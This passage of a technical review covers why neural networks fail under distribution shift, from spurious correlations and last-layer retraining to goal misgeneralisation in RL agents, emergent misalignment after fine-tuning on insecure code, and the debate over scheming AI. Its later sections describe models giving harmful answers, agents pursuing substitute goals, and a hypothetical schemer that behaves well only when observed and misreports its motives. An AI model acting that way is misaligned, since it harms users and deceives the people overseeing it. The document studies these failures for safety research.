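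The reply that quotes their figures also objects that a neural network can infer a hidden cause from other clues. Suppose the model also sees whether each person bought sunscreen, which indicates the weather correctly 90 per cent of the time and has no other connection with ice cream. For someone in shorts who bought sunscreen, the right prediction is now 88 per cent in the sunny town and 70 per cent in the cloudy one. This narrows the gap between the towns from 39 points to 18, and a perfect clue would eliminate it. An answer in the same discussion is that a model trained on fixed data can guess at hidden causes but cannot determine which guess is right without labels for the environments or the results of interventions.

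That answer is right about causes but applies less to prediction. A model can predict well in both towns without knowing that the sun makes people want ice cream, as long as it has clues whose relation to the weather stays the same. Large collections of text and images contain many such clues, so the argument is strongest when the input leaves out something important and the model can't infer it from context.

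### The forecast in 2026

Kirk and Krueger thought this kind of confusion would probably keep scaled-up models from reasoning with human concepts. They thought it was less likely to keep the models from being highly competent, but still likely enough to take seriously. The worry about competence now looks too pessimistic, because large language models can solve research-level problems in mathematics and physics.

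Developers now also give large language models a great deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining them on fixed data. In reinforcement learning, the model acts and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kirk and Krueger left open how much similar later training could achieve. Success therefore suggests that the whole process works well on such problems, but it can't show that pretraining alone would have been enough.

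It also doesn't show how far the model generalised. If the problems are unpublished, the model can't have memorised their solutions from publications, but it may have trained on thousands of calculations that use the same methods. This is closer to removing lookalikes from CLIP's training data than to removing every sketch. CLIP maintained its performance on renditions after the first kind of removal but not after the second. Outsiders can't try the second on a language model without knowing its training data.

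Well-defined physics problems also differ from the shorts example, in which the right answer depends on a hidden cause that can vary between towns. A physics question contains everything needed to answer it, so the right answer is the same in every town. A high score on these problems is good evidence that a model can solve new, demanding problems, but little evidence of how it will perform when a hidden cause changes.

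Experiments with controlled test data still expose failures. In Aguilar and colleagues' 2026 study, for example, the forecasting model TimesFM continued a sine wave fairly well but treated a similar-looking polynomial as a wave too. This shows that broad pretraining can give a model a useful assumption but also lead the model to apply it where it doesn't hold. TimesFM is far narrower than a large language model, so its failure doesn't predict what a language model would do.

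## Failure without a spurious correlation (from 2022)

A network that relies on a shortcut may not have learned the core feature, or it may have learned the feature but given it too little weight. The second problem is much easier to fix because it lies mostly in the readout's weights. Fitting a new readout to ImageNet's labels had already removed most of CLIP's robustness advantage.

### Retraining the readout

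In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first checked what networks learn from Waterbirds. They varied the strength of the correlation between bird and background and trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset. They then tested the networks on birds with backgrounds and on birds against plain grey.

| Training pictures | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, on grey |
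|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network whose training backgrounds always matched did very badly when the background was misleading. But when the background was grey, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. So it had learned features for birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions when the two conflicted. These networks started from parameters learned on ImageNet, which has many categories of bird, so some of their bird features may have come from there rather than from training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other data without pretraining.

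Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, starts with an ordinary network trained on the unbalanced data. They discard its readout, freeze everything else, and fit a new linear readout on a small set in which every group is the same size. They draw this set at random from the validation data ten times and average the ten resulting readouts.

| Task | ERM, worst group | New readout, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | New readout, average |
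|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair in celebrity faces | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence comparison | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The new readout does about as well as group DRO on three of the four tasks, and it needs group labels only for the validation data. Average accuracy falls because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, and the shortcut works for the common groups.

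The method depends on the network having learned the core feature, which LaBonte and Muthukumar call a tenuous assumption. Kirichenko and colleagues tested its limits with images that join a handwritten digit, the easy shortcut, to a second picture that is harder to classify. When the digit always agreed with the label in training, the networks scored zero on the worst group. A new readout still recovered the second picture's class with high accuracy if that picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit agreed with the label only 99 per cent of the time, the new readout worked well for the photographs too. The networks therefore lacked the core feature only when it was much more complex than the shortcut and no training example contradicted the shortcut.

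Some preferences also seem to lie deeper in the network than the readout. Training only a new readout on ImageNet photographs repainted in random styles raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent, a much smaller increase than from training the whole network on them.

### Why a new readout helps

In 2023 LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the last layer improved performance on the worst group even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. If so, this remedy would need no information about groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues investigated why it worked in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025).

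They first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge to the class average. The majority dominates that average, which could bias the original readout. Features of held-out examples do not collapse this way, so a readout fitted to them might be fairer. But Hill and colleagues measured the features on four benchmarks and found no strong sign of collapse, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

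They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set. Refitting clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the held-out set was worse balanced. On Waterbirds and the toxic comments, worst-group accuracy with a new readout correlated above 0.9 with that of a whole network trained at the same balance. The earlier gains came partly from indirect balancing, since the held-out data for Waterbirds, for example, were better balanced than the training data.

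So the fault can be in the readout even when the data caused it, because a new readout fitted to equally unbalanced data tends to make the same errors.

### Whitening the features

A developer who doesn't know the groups can't balance them. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, instead change the features before fitting a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on frozen features. Suppose the features vary along several uncorrelated directions, and let λₖ be the variance in direction k. A weight wₖ contributes a typical amount vₖ = wₖ√λₖ to the output. The max-margin classifier minimises the sum of the squared weights, which equals

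Σ vₖ² / λₖ.

A contribution of 1 therefore adds 1 to the sum if it comes from a direction with a variance of 1, but only 0.04 if the variance is 25. This difference explains why a linear classifier can rely more on a strong spurious feature than on a weaker core feature. Whitening removes the difference by rescaling every direction to a variance of 1. Whitening also brings the classifier closer to the equal margins that Puli and colleagues recommended, because the max-margin classifier on whitened data minimises the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or above, which discourages unnecessarily large margins.

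Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points without any group labels. It also helped significantly on the celebrity faces, but not on sentence comparison. The shortcut in that task is the presence of words such as "not", which may not correspond to a direction of high variance. The method assumes that spurious features vary more than core ones, and Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true.

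### A readout that has seen the test domain

The experiments so far changed how often familiar birds and backgrounds appear together. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, used datasets from DomainBed to test whether the features are also good enough for unfamiliar domains. They trained a ResNet-50 on all but one domain, froze its features, and fitted a linear readout with labelled images from every domain, including the held-out one. They call this "cheating" because developers normally have no labels from the test domain. They still tested the readout on images that weren't used to fit it.

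Accuracy in the left-out domain was about 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods. It was usually close to the accuracy of a whole network trained on all the domains, though in a few cases it was about five points lower. To check whether a large pretrained network simply has so many features that a linear readout can fit almost anything, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the same kind of readout to the pretrained network before it had learned the task. This did not reliably give good results, so the useful features came partly from ordinary training on the other domains.

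The experiment shows that the features contain the necessary information, but not that anyone could find the right readout without labels from the test domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues also proposed a method that doesn't need those labels. It whitens the features of each training domain separately to align the domains, then fits one readout to all of them, constrained so that each domain's average features favour no class. For a new domain, it uses the average of the training domains' adjustments.

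On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, this raised average accuracy from 66.0 to 69.2 per cent with the same frozen features. On VLCS, a set of photographs from four collections, it made almost no difference. It therefore gave less than half of the improvement that came from cheating.

### Copying a robust network

If good features are enough, a network that learns to copy the features of a robust network should become robust too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, tested this with six pretrained "teachers": five CLIP models and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Of the eight test datasets, five were the usual variations on ImageNet, and the other three contained camera-trap pictures, tumour images and sketches.

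For each teacher, they created a "student" with the same architecture and random parameters, and trained it on in-distribution images to minimise the squared distance between its features and the teacher's. Then they froze both networks, fitted a linear readout to each using in-distribution labels, and compared the results. The OOD column for ImageNet is the average over the five variations.

| Teacher and task | Teacher, ID | Student, ID | Teacher, OOD | Student, OOD |
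|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70.4 | 69.9 | 39.4 | 31.6 |
| CLIP ResNet-101, ImageNet | 72.3 | 72.3 | 45.3 | 35.2 |
| CLIP ResNet-50x4, ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.3 | 51.5 | 41.4 |
| CLIP ResNet-50x16, ImageNet | 80.2 | 79.7 | 60.6 | 48.3 |
| CLIP transformer, ImageNet | 79.4 | 73.6 | 57.6 | 37.1 |
| CLIP transformer, tumours | 98.2 | 98.3 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, camera traps (macro F1) | 49.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 13.8 |
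| CLIP ResNet-50, sketches | 87.0 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 64.8 |

Copying helped the students close about half of the average gap in effective robustness between ordinary models and the teachers on the ImageNet variations. But the four convolutional students were still 8 to 12 points less accurate than their teachers on shifted images, even though they matched them on ImageNet itself. The results for the ImageNet transformer, the camera traps and the sketches are harder to interpret, because those students were also worse in distribution and may simply have failed to copy the features.

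Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the remaining gap. If the teacher's features are spuriously correlated with the label, a student that copies those features should have the same correlations, and they should harm its performance about as much as the teacher's.

This argument considers shortcuts to the label but leaves out shortcuts to the teacher's features. Suppose the teacher computes one of its features from the shape of a dog, and fur predicts that feature well in the training photographs. A student can then match the teacher on those photographs by using fur, and fail on a dog without visible fur. The experiment shows that a good target is not enough to make a network robust, but it doesn't rule out spurious correlations of this kind.

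Another possible explanation is that CLIP had seen images like the test images and the students had not. Zhang and colleagues dismiss this because CLIP stayed robust when researchers removed close lookalikes from its training data. The follow-up by Mayilvahanan and colleagues weakens that argument. When they removed all renditions, CLIP's effective robustness dropped most of the way to that of an ImageNet-trained model on sketches and other renditions, but hardly changed on natural photographs.

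This explanation fits only some of the gaps between the convolutional students and their teachers. On average, the students trailed by 15.8 points on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, and by 13.4 on sketches. The teachers' training on renditions probably helped on both. But the students also trailed by an average of 13.5 points on ImageNet-A and 6.6 on ObjectNet, which consist of photographs. Training on renditions can't explain those gaps, though the wider range of photographs in CLIP's training data might.

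### How a network absorbs irrelevant features

Zhang and colleagues propose a mechanism that doesn't require the background to correlate with the label, and call it feature contamination. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input is a sum of many separate features:

x = Σ y · zⱼ · mⱼ (core features) + Σ zⱼ · mⱼ.

Here mⱼ is the direction of feature j and zⱼ is its strength, a random number between 0 and 1. The label sets the sign of the core features but does not affect the background features. A background feature is therefore useless for predicting the label, but its average strength μ is above zero. In the test data, the core features behave as before, but the background strengths lie between −1 and 0.

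The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Unit k votes for one of the classes with a fixed weight aₖ, which is positive for class +1 and negative for class −1. Training minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y · output), which is zero once an example has a margin of at least 1. An example with a smaller margin changes the unit's incoming weights in proportion to

aₖ · y · x if the unit is active, and not at all if it is off.

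For a unit that pushes the output toward class +1, the weight on a core feature changes by aₖ · y · (y · zⱼ) = aₖ · zⱼ, which is positive for both classes. The unit's core weights therefore grow, and it becomes active on class +1 and inactive on class −1.

In the direction of a background feature, the change is aₖ · y · zⱼ, which is positive for class +1 and negative for class −1. If p₊ and p₋ are the shares of each class that activate the unit, the average change is roughly

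½ · aₖ · μ · (p₊ − p₋).

When the unit responds equally often to both classes, the changes cancel. Once it responds to 95 per cent of class +1 and 5 per cent of class −1, the average change is 0.45 · aₖ · μ, and the unit gains weight on every background feature. A unit that pushes the output towards class −1 also gains weight on these features, because aₖ and p₊ − p₋ are both negative, so their product is positive.

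In an invented example, one unit counts toward class +1 and has a core weight of 1, while another counts toward class −1 and has a core weight of −1. Both have a background weight of 0.8. The output is the first unit's response minus the second's. The input belongs to class +1 and has a core strength of 0.5.

| Background strength | Unit for class +1 | Unit for class −1 | Output | Output without ReLU |
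|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In training, the background only makes the active unit respond more strongly, so it does no harm. When the background changes sign, it counteracts the core feature. At −1 it switches the unit off, so the core feature no longer affects the output, even though it is still in the input.

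Without the ReLU, the same background term appears in both units and disappears when the network subtracts one from the other. A linear network also would not learn these background weights, because its units are never off, so p₊ and p₋ are both 1 and the average change is zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that the background weights in a linear network stay close to their small starting values, while those in the ReLU network grow.

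### How far the theory reaches

They also prove that the ReLU network's hinge loss approaches zero on training-like data but stays large on the shifted data. This result is about the loss, not the number of mistakes. In the third row of the table, the loss is 0.9 even though the output has the right sign, so the prediction is correct. The shift is also severe. If the background features merely vanished, as in the second row, the output would be weaker but still clearly positive.

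Some of the theory's other restrictions seem less important. In simulations, contamination also appeared with three other activation functions, with a nonlinear relation between the core features and the label, and with the AdamW optimiser. It also appeared when Zhang and colleagues trained a ReLU network to output the strengths of the core features, a small version of copying a teacher. But a linear network trained on the same task ignored the background.

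The evidence from deep networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues measured how selectively units respond to particular classes. The students' units were more selective than those of untrained networks and became less selective on shifted images, as the theory would predict. But in the later layers of a ResNet-50 and throughout a transformer, units responded unequally to different classes even before training, so unequal responses alone are not evidence that training caused them.

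Heatmaps of the image regions behind a prediction show a similar weakening. A student's predictions depended mostly on the main object in familiar images and depended on it less in shifted images. The same happened when only the style of a picture changed.

In another experiment, they added a brick-red border to every picture in CIFAR-10. The border can't help predict the class because every class has it, yet visualisations of the trained network's features showed clear differences in colour. This suggests that the network encoded the border, but it doesn't suggest that changing the border would cause errors. The 2020 experiment with tinted cats and dogs gives more direct evidence that an irrelevant feature can do harm, although its explanation did not involve units that respond to one class.

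Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on varied data reduces contamination by representing background features in separate linear directions, without discarding them. They compared features from CLIP's ResNet-50 with those from a ResNet-50 trained on the photographs, paintings and cartoons in PACS. A linear classifier predicting an image's domain had an error rate of 0.19 per cent with CLIP's features and 1.02 per cent with the other network's. Accuracy at classifying objects in the held-out sketches was 85.7 per cent for CLIP and 76.5 per cent for the other network. This is weak evidence for the conjecture, because both networks separated the domains almost perfectly and CLIP had probably trained on many sketches. If the conjecture is right, though, methods that try to remove all information about the domain have the wrong aim.

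### Familiar and unfamiliar features

The success of new readouts and the failure of the students are compatible because the experiments tested different shifts. In Waterbirds, the network has already seen the kinds of birds and backgrounds that appear at test time, and only the frequency of their combinations changes. The network's features still describe both correctly, so changing the weights on those features is enough. The students had to process images unlike any in their training data, so the features themselves could change.

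An ImageNet experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues supports this distinction. On a nine-class version of the dataset, a ResNet-50 with an ordinary readout reached 92 per cent accuracy for objects on a black background and 86 per cent for objects on randomly swapped backgrounds. Refitting the readout on images with swapped backgrounds improved accuracy in both cases, and for objects placed over paintings. It helped only slightly on ImageNet-R, where the main difference is the appearance of the objects themselves.

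A new readout worked well on the left-out domains in Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiment, even though those domains were also unfamiliar. That readout was fitted with labelled examples from the test domain, whereas the students' readouts had only in-distribution labels. If a shift weakens some units more than others, a readout fitted in the new domain can give the weakened units more weight, as long as they still respond. A readout fitted before the shift can't make that correction, and no readout can recover a feature once the units that carry it have switched off.

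Fitting new readouts to the students on labelled images from the test domains would help separate these possibilities. If the students then matched the accuracy of teachers with readouts refitted the same way, their features would still contain what the task requires. If they remained well below the teachers, the shift would have damaged the features themselves.

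## Ambiguous goals and rules in agents and language models (from 2022)

In many of the experiments so far, at least a few training examples contradicted the shortcut. If none do, the shortcut and the intended rule fit the data equally well, and only the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. This ambiguity can matter more in systems that act or hold conversations than in image classifiers, because a system that learns the wrong rule may remain fully capable while pursuing the wrong goal.

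### Agents that pursued the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The levels vary, so memorising a route doesn't work. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

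When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), over possible goals R
p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), over fixed policies d, which need not have a goal.

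Here η is the prior probability of each goal or policy. Goal misgeneralisation means that the reward is low but p_agt(τ) is higher than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, the calculation gave a 99.99 per cent probability that a policy heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with 6.7 per cent for a policy that got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

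The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times. The actor and critic had trained on the same levels but learned different substitutes for the coin.

In another game, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Scimeca and colleagues had found the same preference for colour over shape in image classifiers. Random movement would not explain such a strong preference for the gem, although reaching an object is weak evidence of a goal by itself, since even a randomly moving agent usually reaches one in the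 simplified maze of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

The substitute goal doesn't have to match the reward perfectly. In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so finding keys was the hard part. When keys instead outnumbered chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

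### A few levels without the coincidence

Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, and more random levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level still learned to collect them anywhere.

The agent's behavior was harder to correct in a maze with cheese in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent still tended to head for the corner until the region was quite large. This was probably because going to the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese, so the mistake lost little reward. The amount of contradictory data a learner needs therefore depends on both how often the wrong rule fails and how much reward or accuracy it loses.

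### Equal loss, different behaviour

Language models have a similar ambiguity. A language model learns to predict the next token in text from some distribution p. Apart from a constant, its expected loss is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log [p(x) / q(x)],

where q(x) is the probability that the model gives to the sequence x. A sequence that never occurs has p(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that two models can therefore both have the lowest possible loss, on test data as well as training data, and still continue an unfamiliar prompt differently.

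Researchers trained a transformer on strings such as "aabb", which follow two rules: the string has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training distribution, but a model can still satisfy the first rule by adding two b's. The trained models did this for 43.7 per cent of such prompts, averaged over 20 runs, whereas untrained models never did. The researchers then trained one model further on helpful continuations and another on harmful ones. All three kinds of model reached the same test loss but followed the first rule at very different rates.

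Few real prompts have a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has almost the same effect. Suppose a prompt makes up one billionth of the data, and the right answer has a probability of 0.99. A model that instead gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 and the wrong answer 0.99 adds only about 4.5 billionths to its loss. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. In their setting, a model can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence from one that learns from examples and still give wrong answers to sufficiently long prompts.

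They conclude that the theory of statistical generalisation cannot explain such abilities, because it concerns the loss on new data from the training distribution. They attribute the 43.7 per cent to inductive bias, since the test loss did not produce it. The experiment shows that models with equal loss can differ greatly, but not that ordinary training produces such differences, because the two contrasting models needed extra data designed to make them differ. The BERT copies that differed only in their random seeds are better evidence that ordinary training can produce them.

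### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a narrow task, answering requests for help with Python code with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). When asked unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

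One control dataset had the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause this, and the context in which the model supplied it mattered.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate in the original study was 20 per cent on eight questions chosen because they gave interesting results, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Among 12 open models trained on the same kind of code, only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect with both random seeds.

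Training on bad advice causes more misalignment than training on bad code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four much smaller models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 16.7 and 35.0 per cent of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4 per cent after training on good advice in the same fields. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that the standard test is sensitive to prompt length, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

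### Is the broad rule easier to learn?

The insecure code fits both a narrow rule, such as "write unsafe code when someone asks for Python", and a broad one, such as "do harm". Nothing in the data requires the broad rule, so researchers have asked whether that rule is easier to learn.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and identified a feature associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. They also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for its answers. Since so little information was enough, they suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents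 it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow alternative. They trained a model on risky financial advice while raising and lowering the learning rate in different patterns, which might lead it to a different solution. If training could reach a narrow solution this way, some runs should have fitted the advice equally well while giving better answers elsewhere. No run did so to a meaningful degree. The evidence is limited because it comes from one model and one dataset, but it agrees with work by Soligo and colleagues, who, according to Zhang and colleagues, found the general solution much easier to reach.

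Schreiber and Goldstein's results seem to conflict with this. In the open models that became misaligned, an average of 93 per cent of the improvement at writing insecure code came before any detectable misalignment. If the broad rule were the first one a network learns, misalignment should have appeared alongside the coding improvement. Both findings could hold if early training produces a fairly narrow change and further training on the same data favours the broad one. A model partway through training also may not have fitted the data as closely as the runs that Zhang and colleagues compared.

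Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, proposes that the model loses its earlier safety training rather than learning a new rule. A fine-tuned model and the original model, before instruction training, assigned similar probabilities to one harmful answer, while the instruction-trained model assigned it a much lower probability. But Wang and colleagues saw strong emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the loss of such training can't be the whole explanation.

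Giordani also compared the gradients from training on insecure code requested with and without an educational purpose. Even when the code was identical, the gradients for the two kinds of request were often unrelated or opposed. Some of the opposition may come from subtracting the average gradient before the comparison. If the average covers both groups and the groups are distinct, subtracting it makes them point in opposite directions. The comparison still suggests that the model treats the same code differently when the request changes.

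### Contradicting the broad rule

In CoinRun, training on a few levels that contradicted the wrong goal mostly corrected it. Adding harmless examples to harmful data has a more mixed effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the user described being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

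The same happened with code. Models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the mix was insecure code. Asking for the answer in a Python template raised the rate to 25.0 per cent. The educational control had seemed harmless in 2025, but the newer GPT-4.1, when trained on it, gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time if the question mentioned preparing materials for a class.

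The harmless examples rule out "always do harm" but not "do harm when the topic is fish". The model learned something like the second rule and extended it from recipes to other questions about the sea. Adding examples therefore helps only if they contradict the unwanted rule. A randomly placed coin does this, but a safe chicken recipe is consistent with a rule about fish.

### Earlier training as a source of bias

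If the fine-tuning data fit two rules, what the model learned earlier may determine which one it follows. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates the features behind emergent misalignment, to find where those features came from. They found recurring stories about villainous characters and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The question-and-answer format may matter as well as the machine-written style, because Zhang and colleagues produced misalignment with human answers from a question-and-answer site.

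Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the pretraining text directly. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action for an AI assistant.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% |
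| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% |

The added text described situations like those in the questions, but the good examples still reduced misaligned choices from 40 to 6 per cent on questions with no matching text. After identical further training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the first and last models made misaligned choices 34 and 9 per cent of the time. These questions test what a model does by default, not how it generalises from new, ambiguous data.

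Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, did test this, in an artificial language where every task has two valid kinds of answer, labelled aligned and misaligned. They pretrained a small model on a mixture of both, trained it to give only aligned answers, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task in one subject area. For the hardest task, raising the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5 to 100 per cent roughly doubled the later spread to other subject areas, from about 7 to 15 per cent. For the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15 and 18 per cent. Pretraining can therefore affect how far misaligned answers spread after fine-tuning, even when the training in between has suppressed them, but the effect depends on the task.

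The closest parallel to CoinRun is in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), where language models choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. Their motive could be profit or obedience to an invented code of rules called the Charter. The researchers first trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow one motive or the other, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 decisions in which both motives favour the same ship.

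When the motives later conflicted, models trained on documents about the Charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and models trained on documents about profit chose profit 92 per cent of the time. The fine-tuning data were equally ambiguous for both groups, so the difference came from the earlier documents. This is direct evidence that training data can supply the inductive bias for later training.

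That bias was easy to override. When 164 of the 8,192 decisions, or 2 per cent, favoured the other motive, the Charter models' adherence fell from 90 to 13 per cent, and the profit models' from 92 to 46 per cent. Marty and colleagues' compression account helps explain why so few examples can matter. A model that keeps the old motive must also record which 164 decisions are exceptions, which takes about 1,160 bits. It should therefore keep that motive only if the earlier documents made it take fewer bits to encode than its rival, by a margin of more than 1,160.

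Training on descriptions of a rule also had less effect than training on examples of it being applied. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on decisions that demonstrated five of the Charter's seven rules. The largest model followed the other two rules 53 per cent of the time if it had also been trained on documents about the Charter, compared with 19 per cent if it had not. In another model, the documents had a clear effect after ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous decisions, but hardly any after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

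### The dispute over counting rules

Alignment researchers disagree about what such ambiguity implies for more capable AI. Some use counting arguments, which *counting arguments in ai safety* summarizes this way: if there are many more X's than Y's, and no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. Many goals could lead an AI to scheme and so behave well in training, but relatively few are the ones its developers intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the stronger view that current training methods will produce AIs with preferences very unlike those of humans, according to *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of their work. The critique objects that they rely on an analogy with evolution and offer no theory that data could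 test.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would predict severe overfitting. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new examples than succeed, yet trained networks usually generalise well in distribution. They argued that it is a mistake to treat all the rules that fit the data as equally likely, as the no-free-lunch theorem does. Carlsmith responded that they had not covered all the main arguments for scheming. Other critics said that networks avoid overfitting partly because researchers spent years finding methods that work, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming.

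The number of bad rules alone is weak evidence about whether a network will learn one, because some rules are more likely to be learned than others. Suppose each extra bit in a rule's description halves its chance of being learned. Together, a million bad rules that are each 30 bits longer than the intended one would then be about a thousandth as likely to be learned as the intended one. But a single bad rule that is five bits shorter would be 32 times as likely as the intended one. A simplicity bias can therefore make a large number of bad rules unlikely and still lead to the wrong rule.

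The two sides did not make predictions about the experiments described here, but their positions imply some.

| Experiment | If all fitting rules are equally likely | If training strongly favours some rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin always at the right | Erratic play when the coin moves | Similar behaviour in every run | Agents consistently ran right |
| Strings such as "abaa" | Equal numbers of a's and b's almost never | Equal numbers fairly often, if training favours that rule | Equal numbers 43.7% of the time |
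| Insecure code | No consistent change in other answers | A recognisable pattern, if any | Harmful answers, in some models |

The results fit the second column of predictions much better, so equal weighting is a poor model of training. A looser version of Carlsmith's argument doesn't need equal weights. It requires only that many motives fit the data and that nobody has shown that training favours the intended one. The CoinRun and insecure code results support this version, because training clearly favoured some rules over the intended one.

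Others emphasise the data, noting that 2 per cent of levels was enough to make the CoinRun agent mostly pursue the coin. The trading experiment also supports this view, since 2 per cent of decisions outweighed 190 million tokens of earlier training. On this view, developers should worry less about which rules a network tends to learn and more about whether the training data distinguish between those rules.

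That remedy requires situations where the rules lead to different behaviour, and a developer who can recognise the right behaviour. A schemer would try to behave well whenever someone might be observing it, so ordinary training might never contain such a situation. Asking the model about its motives may not help either. In the trading experiment, the Charter models that had switched to profit still discussed and endorsed the Charter about as much as those that followed it.
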